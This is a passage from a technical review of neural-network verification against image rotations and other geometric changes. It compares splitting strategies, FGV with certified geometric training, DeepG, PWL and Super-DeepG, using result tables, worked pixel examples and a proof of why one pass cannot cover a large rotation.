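With the rotation layer in front and no splitting, Mohapatra and colleagues certified rotations averaging 0.627 degrees for a fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, and 0.006 degrees for a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons. A rotation of 0.006 degrees moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.002 of a pixel, so the CIFAR-10 result has no practical value. In contrast, a single pass had certified hue shifts of about 20 degrees of the colour wheel on similar networks.

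The obvious remedy is parameter splitting, which Mohapatra and colleagues call explicit splitting when each piece gets its own pass. Each piece must start from the original image because interpolation blurs the image slightly with every rotation. As *TSS* points out, rotating an image by 15 degrees twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it by 30 degrees once.

Explicit splitting works in principle, but Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would need about 40,000 pieces. Singh and colleagues' verifier took about 1.5 seconds per pass on one small network. At that speed, 40,000 passes would take almost 17 hours for one image.

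### Fine cuts for the pixels, coarse cuts for the network

Most of this work is unnecessary if the pixel bounds need narrow pieces but the classifier does not. Singh and colleagues were the first to use this. They divide the range into batches and each batch into many parts, then compute the pixel ranges for every part with interval arithmetic. The verifier runs once per batch, on the smallest pixel box that contains all the parts of that batch.

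The rotation layer was tested on a single image of the digit 3, with pixel noise of up to 0.001 added before the image was rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. The network had 610 hidden neurons.

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for pixel ranges | Time in the verifier | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
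| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

In the second row, the pixel ranges are nearly perfect, but one box around all the rotated 3s also contains many images that are not rotated 3s. In the third row, each batch covers only half a degree, but interval arithmetic is still too loose over that range. The proof needed both kinds of subdivision, and the finer one added only two and a half minutes.

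Mohapatra and colleagues' implicit splitting extends this idea by merging the parts later, at each neuron. Singh and colleagues merge them at the pixels, which discards the information about which pixel values occur together.

The verifier first bounds the rotated image on each of S sub-intervals. For every neuron in the first hidden layer, it computes one range per sub-interval. It merges these ranges by taking the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound, then bounds the ReLU over the merged range with a single pair of lines. For the next layer, back-substitution through these shared lines gives each neuron a linear function of the image. The verifier evaluates this function on all S sub-intervals, merges the results and draws the next pair of lines. Finally, it bounds the margin on each sub-interval in the same way, and the proof succeeds if the smallest of the S lower bounds is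 positive.

Back-substitution takes the most computation because it multiplies large matrices, and implicit splitting does it once instead of S times. Only the evaluation on the sub-intervals grows with S, but it still takes time in practice. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) measured 33 seconds for Semantify-NN's interval bounds on a batch of 256 rotated digits, against about 0.003 seconds for its own method on a graphics processor.

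In this small example, implicit splitting works as well as explicit splitting. Two pixels follow the curves t² and t² + 0.1 as t goes from 0 to 1, and the margin is the second minus the first, so it is always 0.1. The closest parallel lines above and below the curve t² are 0.25 apart. Bounding each pixel with such lines gives a margin of at least 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the proof fails. If the range is split in half, the lines are only 0.0625 apart on each half, and the bound rises to 0.0375, so the proof succeeds. Both kinds of splitting give this bound because the classifier has no ReLUs, and so no ReLU bounding lines that implicit splitting would have to share between the halves.

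This changes when a ReLU is unstable. In the earlier brightness example with two ReLUs, CROWN's lines gave a lower bound of −0.025, and splitting at b = 0 made the proof succeed by stabilising the ReLU whose input was b. Implicit splitting at zero would not help, because the ranges [−0.15, 0] and [0, 0.15] merge into [−0.15, 0.15], and the verifier then draws the same lines as before and gets the same bound.

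Implicit splitting mainly tightens the layer, unlike explicit splitting, so experiments that vary the two separately can help show where the looseness comes from.

### Half-degree pieces

Without explicit splitting, ten implicit splits raised the certified angles by a factor of about two to five, but the CIFAR-10 angles were still only a few hundredths of a degree. For their main results, Mohapatra and colleagues combined both methods, using explicit pieces of 0.5 degrees with 100 implicit splits in each. The rest of the set-up was the same as for the colour changes. The angles are averages in degrees.

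| Network | One pass | Ten implicit splits | Both kinds of splitting | Attack | Share of attack bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 2 × 1024 | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 | 90% |
| The same, trained against pixel noise | 1.376 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 | 99% |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 | 90% |
| GTSRB, fully connected, 4 × 256 | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 | 94% |
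| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 5 × 2048 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 5 × 10 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 | 35% |

For three other MNIST networks, the certified angles reached 90 to 97 percent of the attack bounds. Training against pixel noise more than doubled the angle that a single pass could certify but lowered the attack bound, so the network became easier to verify but no more robust to rotation.

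A bound of 46.24 degrees in both directions covers 92.5 degrees, which takes 185 explicit pieces and 18,500 sub-intervals, each 0.005 degrees wide. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, a bound of 10.65 degrees in both directions takes about 43 pieces and 4,300 sub-intervals of the same width.

The sample command in Mohapatra and colleagues' code searches up to 100 degrees. Covering both directions takes 400 pieces, with 40,000 sub-intervals in total, which probably explains their estimate of 40,000 partitions. Implicit splitting reduces the number of passes from 40,000 to 400.

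A poor result in one pass doesn't predict a poor result after splitting. For the traffic signs, the single-pass bound is only 0.041 degrees, but splitting raises it to 94 percent of the attack bound. On CIFAR-10 a wide gap between the two bounds remains after splitting, and the rotation layer is probably not the main cause. A single pass certified 0.006 to 0.008 degrees on either side of the original image, so a sub-interval of 0.005 degrees should be narrow enough, at least near that image. The shared lines inside the classifier, however, have to cover a range a hundred times as wide.

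The size of the classifier can't fully explain the gap, because a convolutional CIFAR-10 network of the same design reached 91 percent of its attack bound for hue. Testing narrower explicit pieces would show how much of the remaining gap comes from sharing the lines, but Mohapatra and colleagues report no such test on CIFAR-10.

### Which width matters

They did run one on MNIST, with ten images and a three-layer fully connected network. They varied the width of the explicit pieces from 0.3 to 3 degrees and the number of implicit splits from 1 to 20. Their results are clearer when sorted by sub-interval width, which is the width of the explicit pieces divided by the number of implicit splits.

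| Width of sub-interval | Explicit piece and implicit splits | Average certified angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.3° in 1 | 0.27° |
| 0.3° | 1.5° in 5 | 0° |
| 0.2° | 1° in 5 | 30.2° |
| 0.2° | 2° in 10 | 30.0° |
| 0.2° | 3° in 15 | 0.9° |
| 0.1° | 0.5° in 5 | 40.0° |
| 0.1° | 1° in 10 | 40.0° |
| 0.1° | 2° in 20 | 40.0° |
| 0.06° | 0.3° in 5 | 50.0° |
| 0.06° | 1.2° in 20 | 50.0° |

The width of the explicit piece makes almost no difference up to 2 degrees. Pieces of 0.5 and 2 degrees give the same result if their sub-intervals are equally wide, but the narrower pieces take four times as many passes. In this range, the result depends on the bounds on the rotated pixels, and sharing lines across the network barely affects it. At 3 degrees, the sharing begins to worsen the result. The main experiment's 0.5-degree pieces with 100 splits were finer than this MNIST network needed, since eight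 splits already gave an average of 50 degrees.

However, the averages cluster suspiciously around multiples of ten. If the search stopped at 100 degrees, as in the sample command, an image that passes at every angle adds exactly 10 degrees to a ten-image average. Every entry in the full table equals a multiple of 10 plus a few explicit pieces divided by ten. It seems that each image either passed all the way to 100 degrees or failed within the first few pieces. An average of 50 degrees would then mean that five images passed completely and five failed almost immediately.

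It is unclear why half the digits fail so early, since these networks classify 98 to 99 percent of unrotated digits correctly. Loose bounds are probably not the reason if the 200 images of the main experiment split the same way. The average attack bound for this network was 49.76 degrees. The images that pass up to 100 degrees would account for nearly all of that average, so the attack must have succeeded within a few degrees on the others.

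An average certified angle is a poor guide to a typical image. *TSS* uses the averages to compute upper bounds on the certified rate. If the average is 46.24 degrees, at most 46.24/50 = 92.48 percent of the images can be certified up to 50 degrees, since a larger share would push the average higher. For the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the bound at 30 degrees is 14.81/30 = 49.37 percent. The true rates could be much lower. With the all-or-nothing pattern, the rate for MNIST at 50 degrees would be about 46 percent, even though it is checked against only one random wrong class instead of all nine.

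### Why one pass cannot cover a large turn

Explicit splitting would still be needed even with perfect pixel bounds, because the theorem that limits single passes over the colour wheel also applies here. If a verifier with linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, using the same lines at every neuron for all of them, it also certifies every weighted average of those images, which together form their convex hull.

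The proof traces the verifier's steps through the network. Let y and z be two images from the set, and let x be a weighted average of them.

In the first layer, each neuron's input is an affine function of the image, so its value for x is the same weighted average of its values for y and z, and lies between them. The verifier's range for the neuron contains both of these values, so it also contains the value for x. The two lines that bound the ReLU are valid everywhere in that range, so they are valid for x.

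For a neuron in a later layer, back-substitution gives lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of the image. These bounds also hold for x, because the lines in all earlier layers are valid for x. A linear function's value at x lies between its values at y and z, so the lower bound at x is no lower than the bottom of the neuron's range, and the upper bound is no higher than the top. The neuron's true value for x therefore lies in the range, so its lines are valid for x too. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

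At the output, the verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin that is positive for every image in the set. Because the bound is linear and x is an average of two of these images, the bound is also positive for x. The true margin for x is at least as large, so the verifier has also proved that the network classifies x correctly. The same argument applies to averages of more than two images.

Averaging two rotated copies of an image can produce an image of something else. Mohapatra and colleagues show two rotated 3s whose average looks like an 8. This is easiest to picture with an upright 3 and a copy rotated by half a turn. The copy is open on the right instead of the left, so overlaying the two closes the loops.

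An ideal classifier would label both rotated digits as 3 and their average as 8. A single pass can't certify the two 3s together on such a classifier, because it would also have to prove that the average is a 3. Tighter lines can't help, and a better classifier makes certification harder, because only a network that misclassifies the average could be certified. The two digits therefore need separate passes.

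Wide explicit pieces fail even with many implicit splits. At the widths Mohapatra and colleagues tested, the likely cause is that a wider piece makes more ReLUs unstable and gives the others wider ranges, which loosens the shared lines. They suggest that the theorem may explain the failure, but this is doubtful at those widths. Two copies of a digit rotated 3 degrees apart are offset by half a pixel 10 pixels from the centre, and by a full pixel in the corners. Their average is a slightly blurred digit, which a good network should still read correctly.

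The theorem applies however the verifier bounds the rotated pixels, whether with Semantify-NN's layer or with dedicated transformation bounds, as long as one set of lines serves the whole range of angles. It does not apply to exact solvers and branch-and-bound verifiers, because they split the range or the neurons into cases. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* still names input splitting as the usual way to deal with large changes of this kind. A better encoding of rotation can let each piece cover more angles, but some ranges of rotation will always need more than one piece.

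## Rotation by interval arithmetic on a GPU

Mohapatra and colleagues considered 40,000 pieces per image far too many because their verifier took too long on each piece. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and VMware Research, presents the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which handles 100,000 pieces in about half a second per image. FGV uses interval bounds for both the image change and the classifier. It covers rotation, scaling, shear, translation, brightness and contrast.

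As in the two-pixel example, interval bounds through the perturbation layer are no better than the pixel box. FGV's only advantage over a pixel box for the whole rotation is that it can split the range of angles into pieces. Verification therefore depends on making those pieces narrow, with help from a training method that the team built around the verifier.

### The range of one pixel

Take the new pixel at (10, 0) again. At angle θ its source point is (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ). Let θ vary from 20 to 20.25 degrees. FGV bounds the two coordinates separately, which puts the horizontal one between 9.382 and 9.397 and the vertical one between 3.420 and 3.461. The source point therefore stays between the same four old pixels, and bilinear interpolation gives them these weights:

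| Old pixel | Horizontal weight | Vertical weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 3) | 0.603 to 0.618 | 0.539 to 0.580 | 0.325 to 0.358 |
| (10, 3) | 0.382 to 0.397 | 0.539 to 0.580 | 0.206 to 0.230 |
| (9, 4) | 0.603 to 0.618 | 0.420 to 0.461 | 0.253 to 0.285 |
| (10, 4) | 0.382 to 0.397 | 0.420 to 0.461 | 0.160 to 0.183 |

If all four old pixels are white, the new pixel is exactly 1 at every angle. But the ranges of the products add up to a range of about 0.94 to 1.06, and FGV passes on this wider range. In a black area every product is zero, so the range is exact.

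For a white pixel at distance r from the centre and a piece w radians wide, the range is about 2r(|sin θ| + |cos θ|)w wide. Halving w halves this error, but it would quarter the error of linear bounds on a smooth curve.

FGV does not use Singh and colleagues' second bound, the range of the old pixels' values, which would remove the error for the white pixel. In the team's worked example, which scales a 3-by-3 image by up to 2 percent, the top left pixel gets an upper bound of 0.57, although the old pixels used to compute it have values of at most 0.55.

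### One grid for a whole test set

A graphics processor is fast when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. Interpolation does not fit this well, because each new pixel depends on different old pixels, and the number of old pixels varies from place to place. The team therefore computes far more than it needs and discards most of the results.

FGV first computes the ranges of the source coordinates for all new pixels together. It then computes the weight of every old pixel for every new pixel, which makes 784 × 784, or about 615,000, weights for an MNIST digit. Typically more than 99 percent of the entries in this table, called the interpolation grid, are zero, so FGV keeps only the nonzero weights in a list, along with the row and column of each old pixel. A second list holds the number of nonzero weights for each new pixel. In the 3-by-3 example, 25 of the 81 weights are nonzero,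 and the second list is 4, 2, 4, 2, 1, 2, 4, 2, 4. Finally, FGV multiplies each nonzero weight by the value of its old pixel and uses the second list to add up the products for each new pixel.

Only this last step uses the image. The grid depends only on the angle range and the image size, so the same grid works for every image and every colour channel. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team verified 10,000 images at a time. Their times per image are averages over these batches, and verifying a single image would still require computing the whole grid.

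FGV's lead over Semantify-NN in computing interval bounds on the rotated pixels is not limited to MNIST:

| Batch | Semantify-NN | FGV on a CPU, one image at a time | FGV on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 MNIST images | 33.1 s | 0.25 s | 0.0029 s |
| 128 CIFAR-10 images | 22.8 s | 0.11 s | 0.0026 s |
| 128 Tiny ImageNet images | 62.8 s | 0.28 s | 0.0030 s |

The middle column shows that the graphics processor explains only part of the gain. Without it, FGV was still 135 to 221 times as fast. The team credits the algorithm, but the test can't separate the effect of a better algorithm from that of better-written code.

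Speed of this order makes training possible. MNIST has 60,000 training images, or 235 batches of 256. Semantify-NN's bounds would add more than two hours to each pass through them, while a whole pass with FGV takes 3.5 seconds.

### Where 100,000 pieces come from

The number of pieces follows from the split widths in the paper's appendix, *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, and varies enormously:

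| Images and change | Split width | Pieces | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.25° | 240 | 0.00045 s |
| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels each way | 0.05 pixels | 6,400 | 0.009 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 0.47 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | several | 640,000 | 2.7 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 0.001° | 10,000 | 0.29 s |

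DeepG, a verifier that uses dedicated transformation bounds, needed the CIFAR-10 rotation split into 20 one-degree pieces when Cohen and colleagues ran it on a different network.

The interval bounds inside the classifier must be the reason for such narrow pieces, since the dependency problem widens those bounds from layer to layer. Loose pixel bounds can't be the reason, because the widest pixel range in a rotated CIFAR-10 image averaged 0.00017, about a twenty-third of one grey level. At that width the set of images is practically a single image. For the MNIST networks, 240 pieces were enough, with a much larger average widest pixel range of 0.124.

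### Training the network to suit the verifier

Certified geometric training, or CGT, attacks this growth directly. For each batch of training images the program draws a random angle θ from the full range and puts a small interval around it, from θ − ν to θ + ν. The loss has two parts:

L = κ·ℓ(f(g_x(θ)), c) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(f̂(g_x([θ − ν, θ + ν])), c).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard loss that is small when the correct class c scores well above the others. The first part is ordinary training on a rotated image. The second uses the worst-case scores f̂ over the interval, which are FGV's lower bound for the correct class and its upper bounds for the others.

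Suppose there are two classes, and over the interval the correct one scores between 2.0 and 2.4, and the other between 0.9 and 1.5. The worst case is 2.0 against 1.5, with a loss of 0.47. With the same midpoints but no spread, the scores would be 2.2 and 1.2 and the loss 0.31. So gradient descent favours weights that give the right answer and keep the ranges narrow.

An ideal loss would average the second part over all the pieces of the range, but that would multiply the training time by the number of pieces. Training instead uses random intervals, which cover the range on average. It begins with the ordinary loss alone, then ν grows slowly from zero and κ falls from 1 to 0.5.

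The final interval is one to five times as wide as the pieces in the proof. Widening it generally lowers clean accuracy and raises the certified rate. For CIFAR-10 images under rotation and shear, the narrowest interval tested gave a clean accuracy of 73.5 percent and a certified rate of 45.6 percent, while the widest gave 66.6 and 50.8 percent. The best certified rate, 51.7 percent, came at a width slightly below the widest.

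### What the team certified

The team compared CGT and FGV with DeepG on networks of the same architecture. The DeepG networks were trained differently, on randomly transformed images with adversarial pixel noise. All figures are percentages.

| Images and change | CGT, clean | CGT and FGV, certified | Noise training, clean | Noise training and DeepG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1 | 94.2 | 99.1 | 86.0 |
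| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels each way | 99.2 | 89.8 | 99.1 | 77.0 |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 99.1 | 92.6 | 99.3 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 80.5 | 63.2 | 71.2 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shear | 70.1 | 51.0 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 71.3 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 43.0 |

FGV's certified rates are each based on 10,000 images, but DeepG's are based on only 100 because DeepG took between 19 seconds and six minutes per image. On DeepG's 100 images, CGT and FGV reached 65 percent for the CIFAR-10 rotation, the same as DeepG, and 49 percent for the last row. The network in that row scored 42.3 percent on the full test set, so a sample of 100 can easily be seven points off.

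Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and larger images, and nobody had certified networks deterministically against geometric changes at that scale before. A seven-layer network trained for rotations of up to 5 degrees had a clean accuracy of 26.0 percent and a certified rate of 13.1 percent. A larger network, a WideResNet, reached 32.2 and 17.4 percent. The low accuracy is a significant drawback. Cohen and colleagues later certified 18 percent of 100 images for the same rotation on a network with 59 percent clean accuracy and no geometric training.

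In the last experiment, a network predicts a steering angle from a road photograph that may be rotated by up to 2 degrees. Because this task has no correct class, the loss penalises the distance of both the lower and the upper bound from the true angle. The certified error below is the larger of the two bounds' average errors.

| Training | Average error | Certified error | Width of certified range |
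|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on rotated images | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| The same with dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. CGT seems to have a similar effect, since it made the predictions more accurate than ordinary training did, though less accurate than dropout did. The certified ranges differ much more than the accuracies. A range of 180 degrees covers every angle the network could output, so FGV proved nothing for the first two networks. Their actual steering may vary less than that. Running them on a few hundred rotated copies of each photograph would have shown how much it varies, but the team reports no such test.

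### Is it the training or the verifier?

The team concludes that training networks for certifiability and using a fast, less precise verifier is more effective than using precise bounds on networks without such training. Their main comparison changes the network and the verifier together, so it cannot establish this, but other experiments change one at a time.

With FGV as the verifier throughout, the team compared four kinds of training. All of them used randomly transformed images.

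| Training | MNIST translation, clean | Certified | CIFAR-10 rotation, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed images only | 99.4 | 0 | 83.7 | 0.04 |
| With an attack's pixel noise | 99.4 | 0 | 76.7 | 38.8 |
| With interval bounds on a pixel box | 98.5 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| CGT | 99.2 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 63.2 |

FGV's results therefore depend almost entirely on how the network was trained. On MNIST, the older kind of interval training, which puts the same pixel box around every image, already gave most of the gain, and CGT's more accurate ranges added seven points. On CIFAR-10, those ranges added 17 points of certified rate and 18 of clean accuracy, but the comparison favors CGT. The pixel box was 4/255 wide, about 18 times the widest pixel range in CGT's own training, and the team tried no other size. A smaller box might have closed part of the gap.

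Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) had also varied the verifier in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced DeepG. They used the same MNIST translation and six kinds of training. Both columns use linear bounds inside the network, so "interval" here refers only to the bounds on the pixels. The rates are shares of the images that the network classifies correctly to begin with.

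| Training | Interval | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 12.0 |
| Translated images | 0 | 46.5 |
| Pixel noise from an attack | 0 | 20.2 |
| Interval-style training on a pixel box | 1.0 | 17.0 |
| Translated images and pixel noise | 0 | 77.0 |
| Translated images and interval-style training | 42.0 | 66.0 |

The precise verifier's rate also depends on training, rising from 12 to 77 percent, but the training it needs is of a different kind that reduces accuracy less. Precise bounds also raise the rate on the interval-trained network by 24 points, so a network trained for loose bounds can still be verified with precise ones.

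It is less clear how much precision would help on CGT's own networks. Cohen and colleagues verified them with Super-DeepG, their GPU version of DeepG, and adjusted its split width until the certified rates matched FGV's. Super-DeepG could use much wider pieces, 2 degrees instead of 0.25 on MNIST and 0.0125 instead of 0.0002 on CIFAR-10, but this saved little or no time. FGV was about 85 times as fast on MNIST, and the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-10. FGV is therefore a good choice on these networks, at least up to its own certified rate. Because the rates were matched by design, the experiment doesn't show whether Super-DeepG could have certified more than 63 percent on CIFAR-10 with narrower pieces.

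The MNIST rotation result no longer supports the team's conclusion, because FGV's eight-point lead in the certified rate came from DeepG's coarse splitting. DeepG certified 86.0 percent with pieces of 6 degrees. Cohen and colleagues found that with pieces of one degree, it certifies 98 percent on the same network, which is every image that the network classifies correctly without rotation. The finer splitting took DeepG about four times as long, and it was already thousands of times slower than FGV.

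For the CIFAR-10 rotation, the certified rates were equal from the start, and CGT's advantage is its clean accuracy of 80.5 percent against 71.2. Some of that gap may come from the details of the noise training, because the team's own version of that training reached 76.7 percent. The best remaining evidence for CGT is the MNIST result with four changes at once, 92.6 percent against 34.0. Finer pieces might help DeepG there too, but a slow verifier can't split four parameters very finely.

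Besides being fast, interval bounds often train networks to a higher certified rate than tighter bounds do. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) proves that with a perfect optimiser, strictly tighter bounds would give a certified rate at least as high. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the gap to the loss under tighter bounds, which jumps and reacts strongly to small changes in the weights, making it hard for gradient descent to find good networks. For example, CROWN's rule for the lower line of a ReLU switches the slope abruptly between 0 and 1, while interval bounds have no such switch. These findings support training with interval bounds, but they don't determine which verifier to use afterwards.

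CGT can also be used only by whoever trains the network. An authority assessing a finished classifier must take its weights as they are, and FGV falls far behind on networks without geometric training. Cohen and colleagues found that its certified rate on such networks levelled off at 23 percent for the CIFAR-10 rotation. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, therefore develop tighter bounds that work with any training, and call this the more challenging general case.

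## Bounding the whole rotation at once: DeepG, PWL and Super-DeepG

DeepG, a verifier by Balunović and colleagues, treats each pixel's value as a single function of the rotation angle and bounds its graph with one straight line below and one above. This avoids the errors that add up when a verifier bounds each operation of a rotation separately.

For a white pixel in a white area, separate interval bounds on its weights allowed any value up to 2.8. But the pixel's value is 1 at every angle, so DeepG's two lines are flat and almost touch. The same method works for scaling, shear, translation and combinations of them. With more than one parameter, the lines become planes.

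### One pixel in three steps

The best pair of lines leaves the smallest average gap around the curve. Computing that average exactly would require the pixel's value at every angle, so DeepG fits the lines to a few sampled angles and corrects the lines afterwards.

Balunović and colleagues work through an example for one pixel of a handwritten digit, 2.55 pixels from the centre, with rotations φ from 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians). The first five rows of the table are their samples, and the last row is the end of the range, which they did not sample.

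| Angle φ | In degrees | Pixel value | Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.9φ | Shifted line, 0.97 − 0.9φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 22.9 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 28.6 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 40.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.785 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

**Fitting.** Among all lines that stay on or below the five samples, DeepG picks the one with the smallest average distance to them. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle quickly. The resulting line, 1.07 − 0.9φ, touches the first and last samples. It is not yet a valid lower bound because it is above the pixel's value at some angles. At 45 degrees the line is at 0.36 and the pixel is at 0.30, and at 0 degrees the line is at 1.07, which is brighter than white.

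**Limiting the error.** DeepG then bounds how far the line rises above the curve anywhere in the range. If this excess changes by at most L per radian, then on an interval of width w it is at most its value at the centre plus Lw/2. For this pixel, the source point moves by 2.55 pixels per radian, so bilinear interpolation changes the value by at most 2.55 × √2 = 3.6 per radian. The line changes by 0.9 per radian, so L = 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5 is safe for any image.

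DeepG computes a tighter L for each interval from the pixels that the source point passes. It keeps splitting the interval with the highest upper limit and drops intervals that cannot contain the maximum. It stops when the highest upper limit is within a chosen tolerance of the largest excess it has found. Here the tolerance is 0.02 and the largest excess found is 0.08, so the true maximum lies between 0.08 and 0.10.

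**Shifting.** Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is below the curve at every angle.

DeepG finds the upper line in the same way. Here the fit is 1.02 − 0.25φ, which passes through the second and third samples. Before DeepG shifts the upper line, the two lines are about 0.3 apart on average. Flat lines would have to be at least 0.68 apart, because the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.30.

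### How precise the lines have to be

In the example, the shift accounts for a third of the gap between the lines. More samples and a smaller tolerance reduce it. Balunović and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the average gap is very likely to come within the tolerance of the best possible one. They also measured how much precision a proof needs, for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5 percent:

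| Samples | Tolerance | Average gap between lines | Certified | Time for the lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Making the tolerance ten times smaller raised the certified rate by 42 points and took almost no extra time. Further refinement took 38 times as long and added less than two points. At practical settings, DeepG's lines are therefore close to the best possible pair of straight lines.

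### The test against separate operations

Balunović and colleagues also built the obvious competitor. They wrote linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in the image change, and passed the result to the same network verifier, DeepPoly. The certified rates were:

| Change | Interval bounds on each operation | Linear bounds on each operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
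| Scaling up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shear up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

This is close to a direct test of the idea behind Semantify-NN's rotation layer, and dedicated transformation bounds do clearly better. However, the competitor had no equivalent of Semantify-NN's implicit splitting, which tightens the layer without a full verifier pass for each sub-interval. The experiments for Super-DeepG, DeepG's successor, did not include a new run of Semantify-NN either, because earlier work had found it less precise than DeepG and slower than FGV.

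The rotation experiments compared DeepG with interval bounds on the pixels only. Both methods used the same pieces, took about the same computing time and used DeepPoly for the network. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, interval bounds certified 28.4 percent of the images and DeepG certified 87.8 percent. These percentages count only images that the network classifies correctly without rotation, so they correspond to 21 and 65 of 74 images. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, interval bounds certified 7.1 percent and DeepG certified 87.8 percent.

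For rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG's more precise pixel bounds helped much more on one of two larger CIFAR-10 networks than on the other. On a 312,000-neuron network trained against pixel noise from an attack, DeepG's lines allowed proofs for 91.1 percent of images, compared with 1.3 percent for interval bounds. On a 558,000-neuron network trained with interval-style bounds, the rates were 82.2 and 77.8 percent, but clean accuracy was only 40.2 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the smaller network. Computing the lines took 25 seconds on average, while DeepPoly took 9 minutes per image on the smaller network and 28 on the larger.

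### More than one line on each side

Even the best single straight line fits a strongly curved graph badly. Batten and colleagues' method, PWL (piecewise linear), therefore allows several lines below the graph and several above it. At each angle, the lower bound is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper lines.

To find two lines for each bound, PWL first fits a single line on each side of the curve. It then cuts the range in two, for the lower bound at the sample where the single upper line is furthest above the curve, and for the upper bound at the sample where the single lower line is furthest below it. It fits one line to each part. Each line minimises the distance to the samples in its own part, but must stay below all samples in the range for the lower bound, or above them for the upper bound. The error search and the shift work as in DeepG.

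For the example pixel, a second upper line through the last two samples would be 1.665 − 1.75φ. At 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.44, but the single upper line allows values up to 0.845. The second line lowers that limit to 0.44, before any shift.

Adding a second line does not tighten the lower bound. The pixel's curve is concave and the maximum of several straight lines is convex, so no combination of lower lines can rise above the chord between the ends of the curve. Splitting the range at 0.4 radians and verifying each half separately gives each half its own chord, which reduces the largest gap between the fitted lower lines and the samples from 0.21 to 0.03.

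The attraction of extra lines is that they need only one call to the network verifier, while every additional piece needs another. This matters to Batten and colleagues because they use VENUS, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which can take many minutes per call. Without any splitting, and with a limit of 30 minutes, they tested 50 digits on a small convolutional network:

| Change | Certified with one line | Certified with two lines |
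|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | 20% | 48% |
| Shear up to 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling up to 1.3 times | 0% | 10% |
| Translation up to 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

On a small two-layer network, the extra lines hardly mattered. For shear on this network, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80 percent of the digits with one line, and proofs for 26 percent with two. These add up to more than 100 percent, so if both runs used the same 50 digits, at least three digits had both a reported counterexample and a proof. The counterexamples for those digits must be combinations of pixel values that fit between the lines but that no shear produces. They are possible because the region between the lines, which VENUS checks exactly, is larger than the set of changed images.

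The benefit of a second line shrinks when the pieces are narrow. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in ten pieces, DeepG had certified 86 of the 98 digits that the network classifies correctly. VENUS raised this to 89 with one line and 91 with two. For a combination of rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, VENUS with one line raised the rate from 54.2 to 65 percent, and the second line added one point. (Batten and colleagues describe the MNIST pieces as 3 degrees wide, but ten pieces cover the range from −30 to 30 degrees only if each is 6 degrees wide.)

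### The same lines on a graphics processor

Super-DeepG instead keeps one line on each side and makes the computation fast enough to handle many narrow pieces. It does this by replacing the two steps of DeepG that run poorly on a graphics processor, the linear program and the interval-by-interval search.

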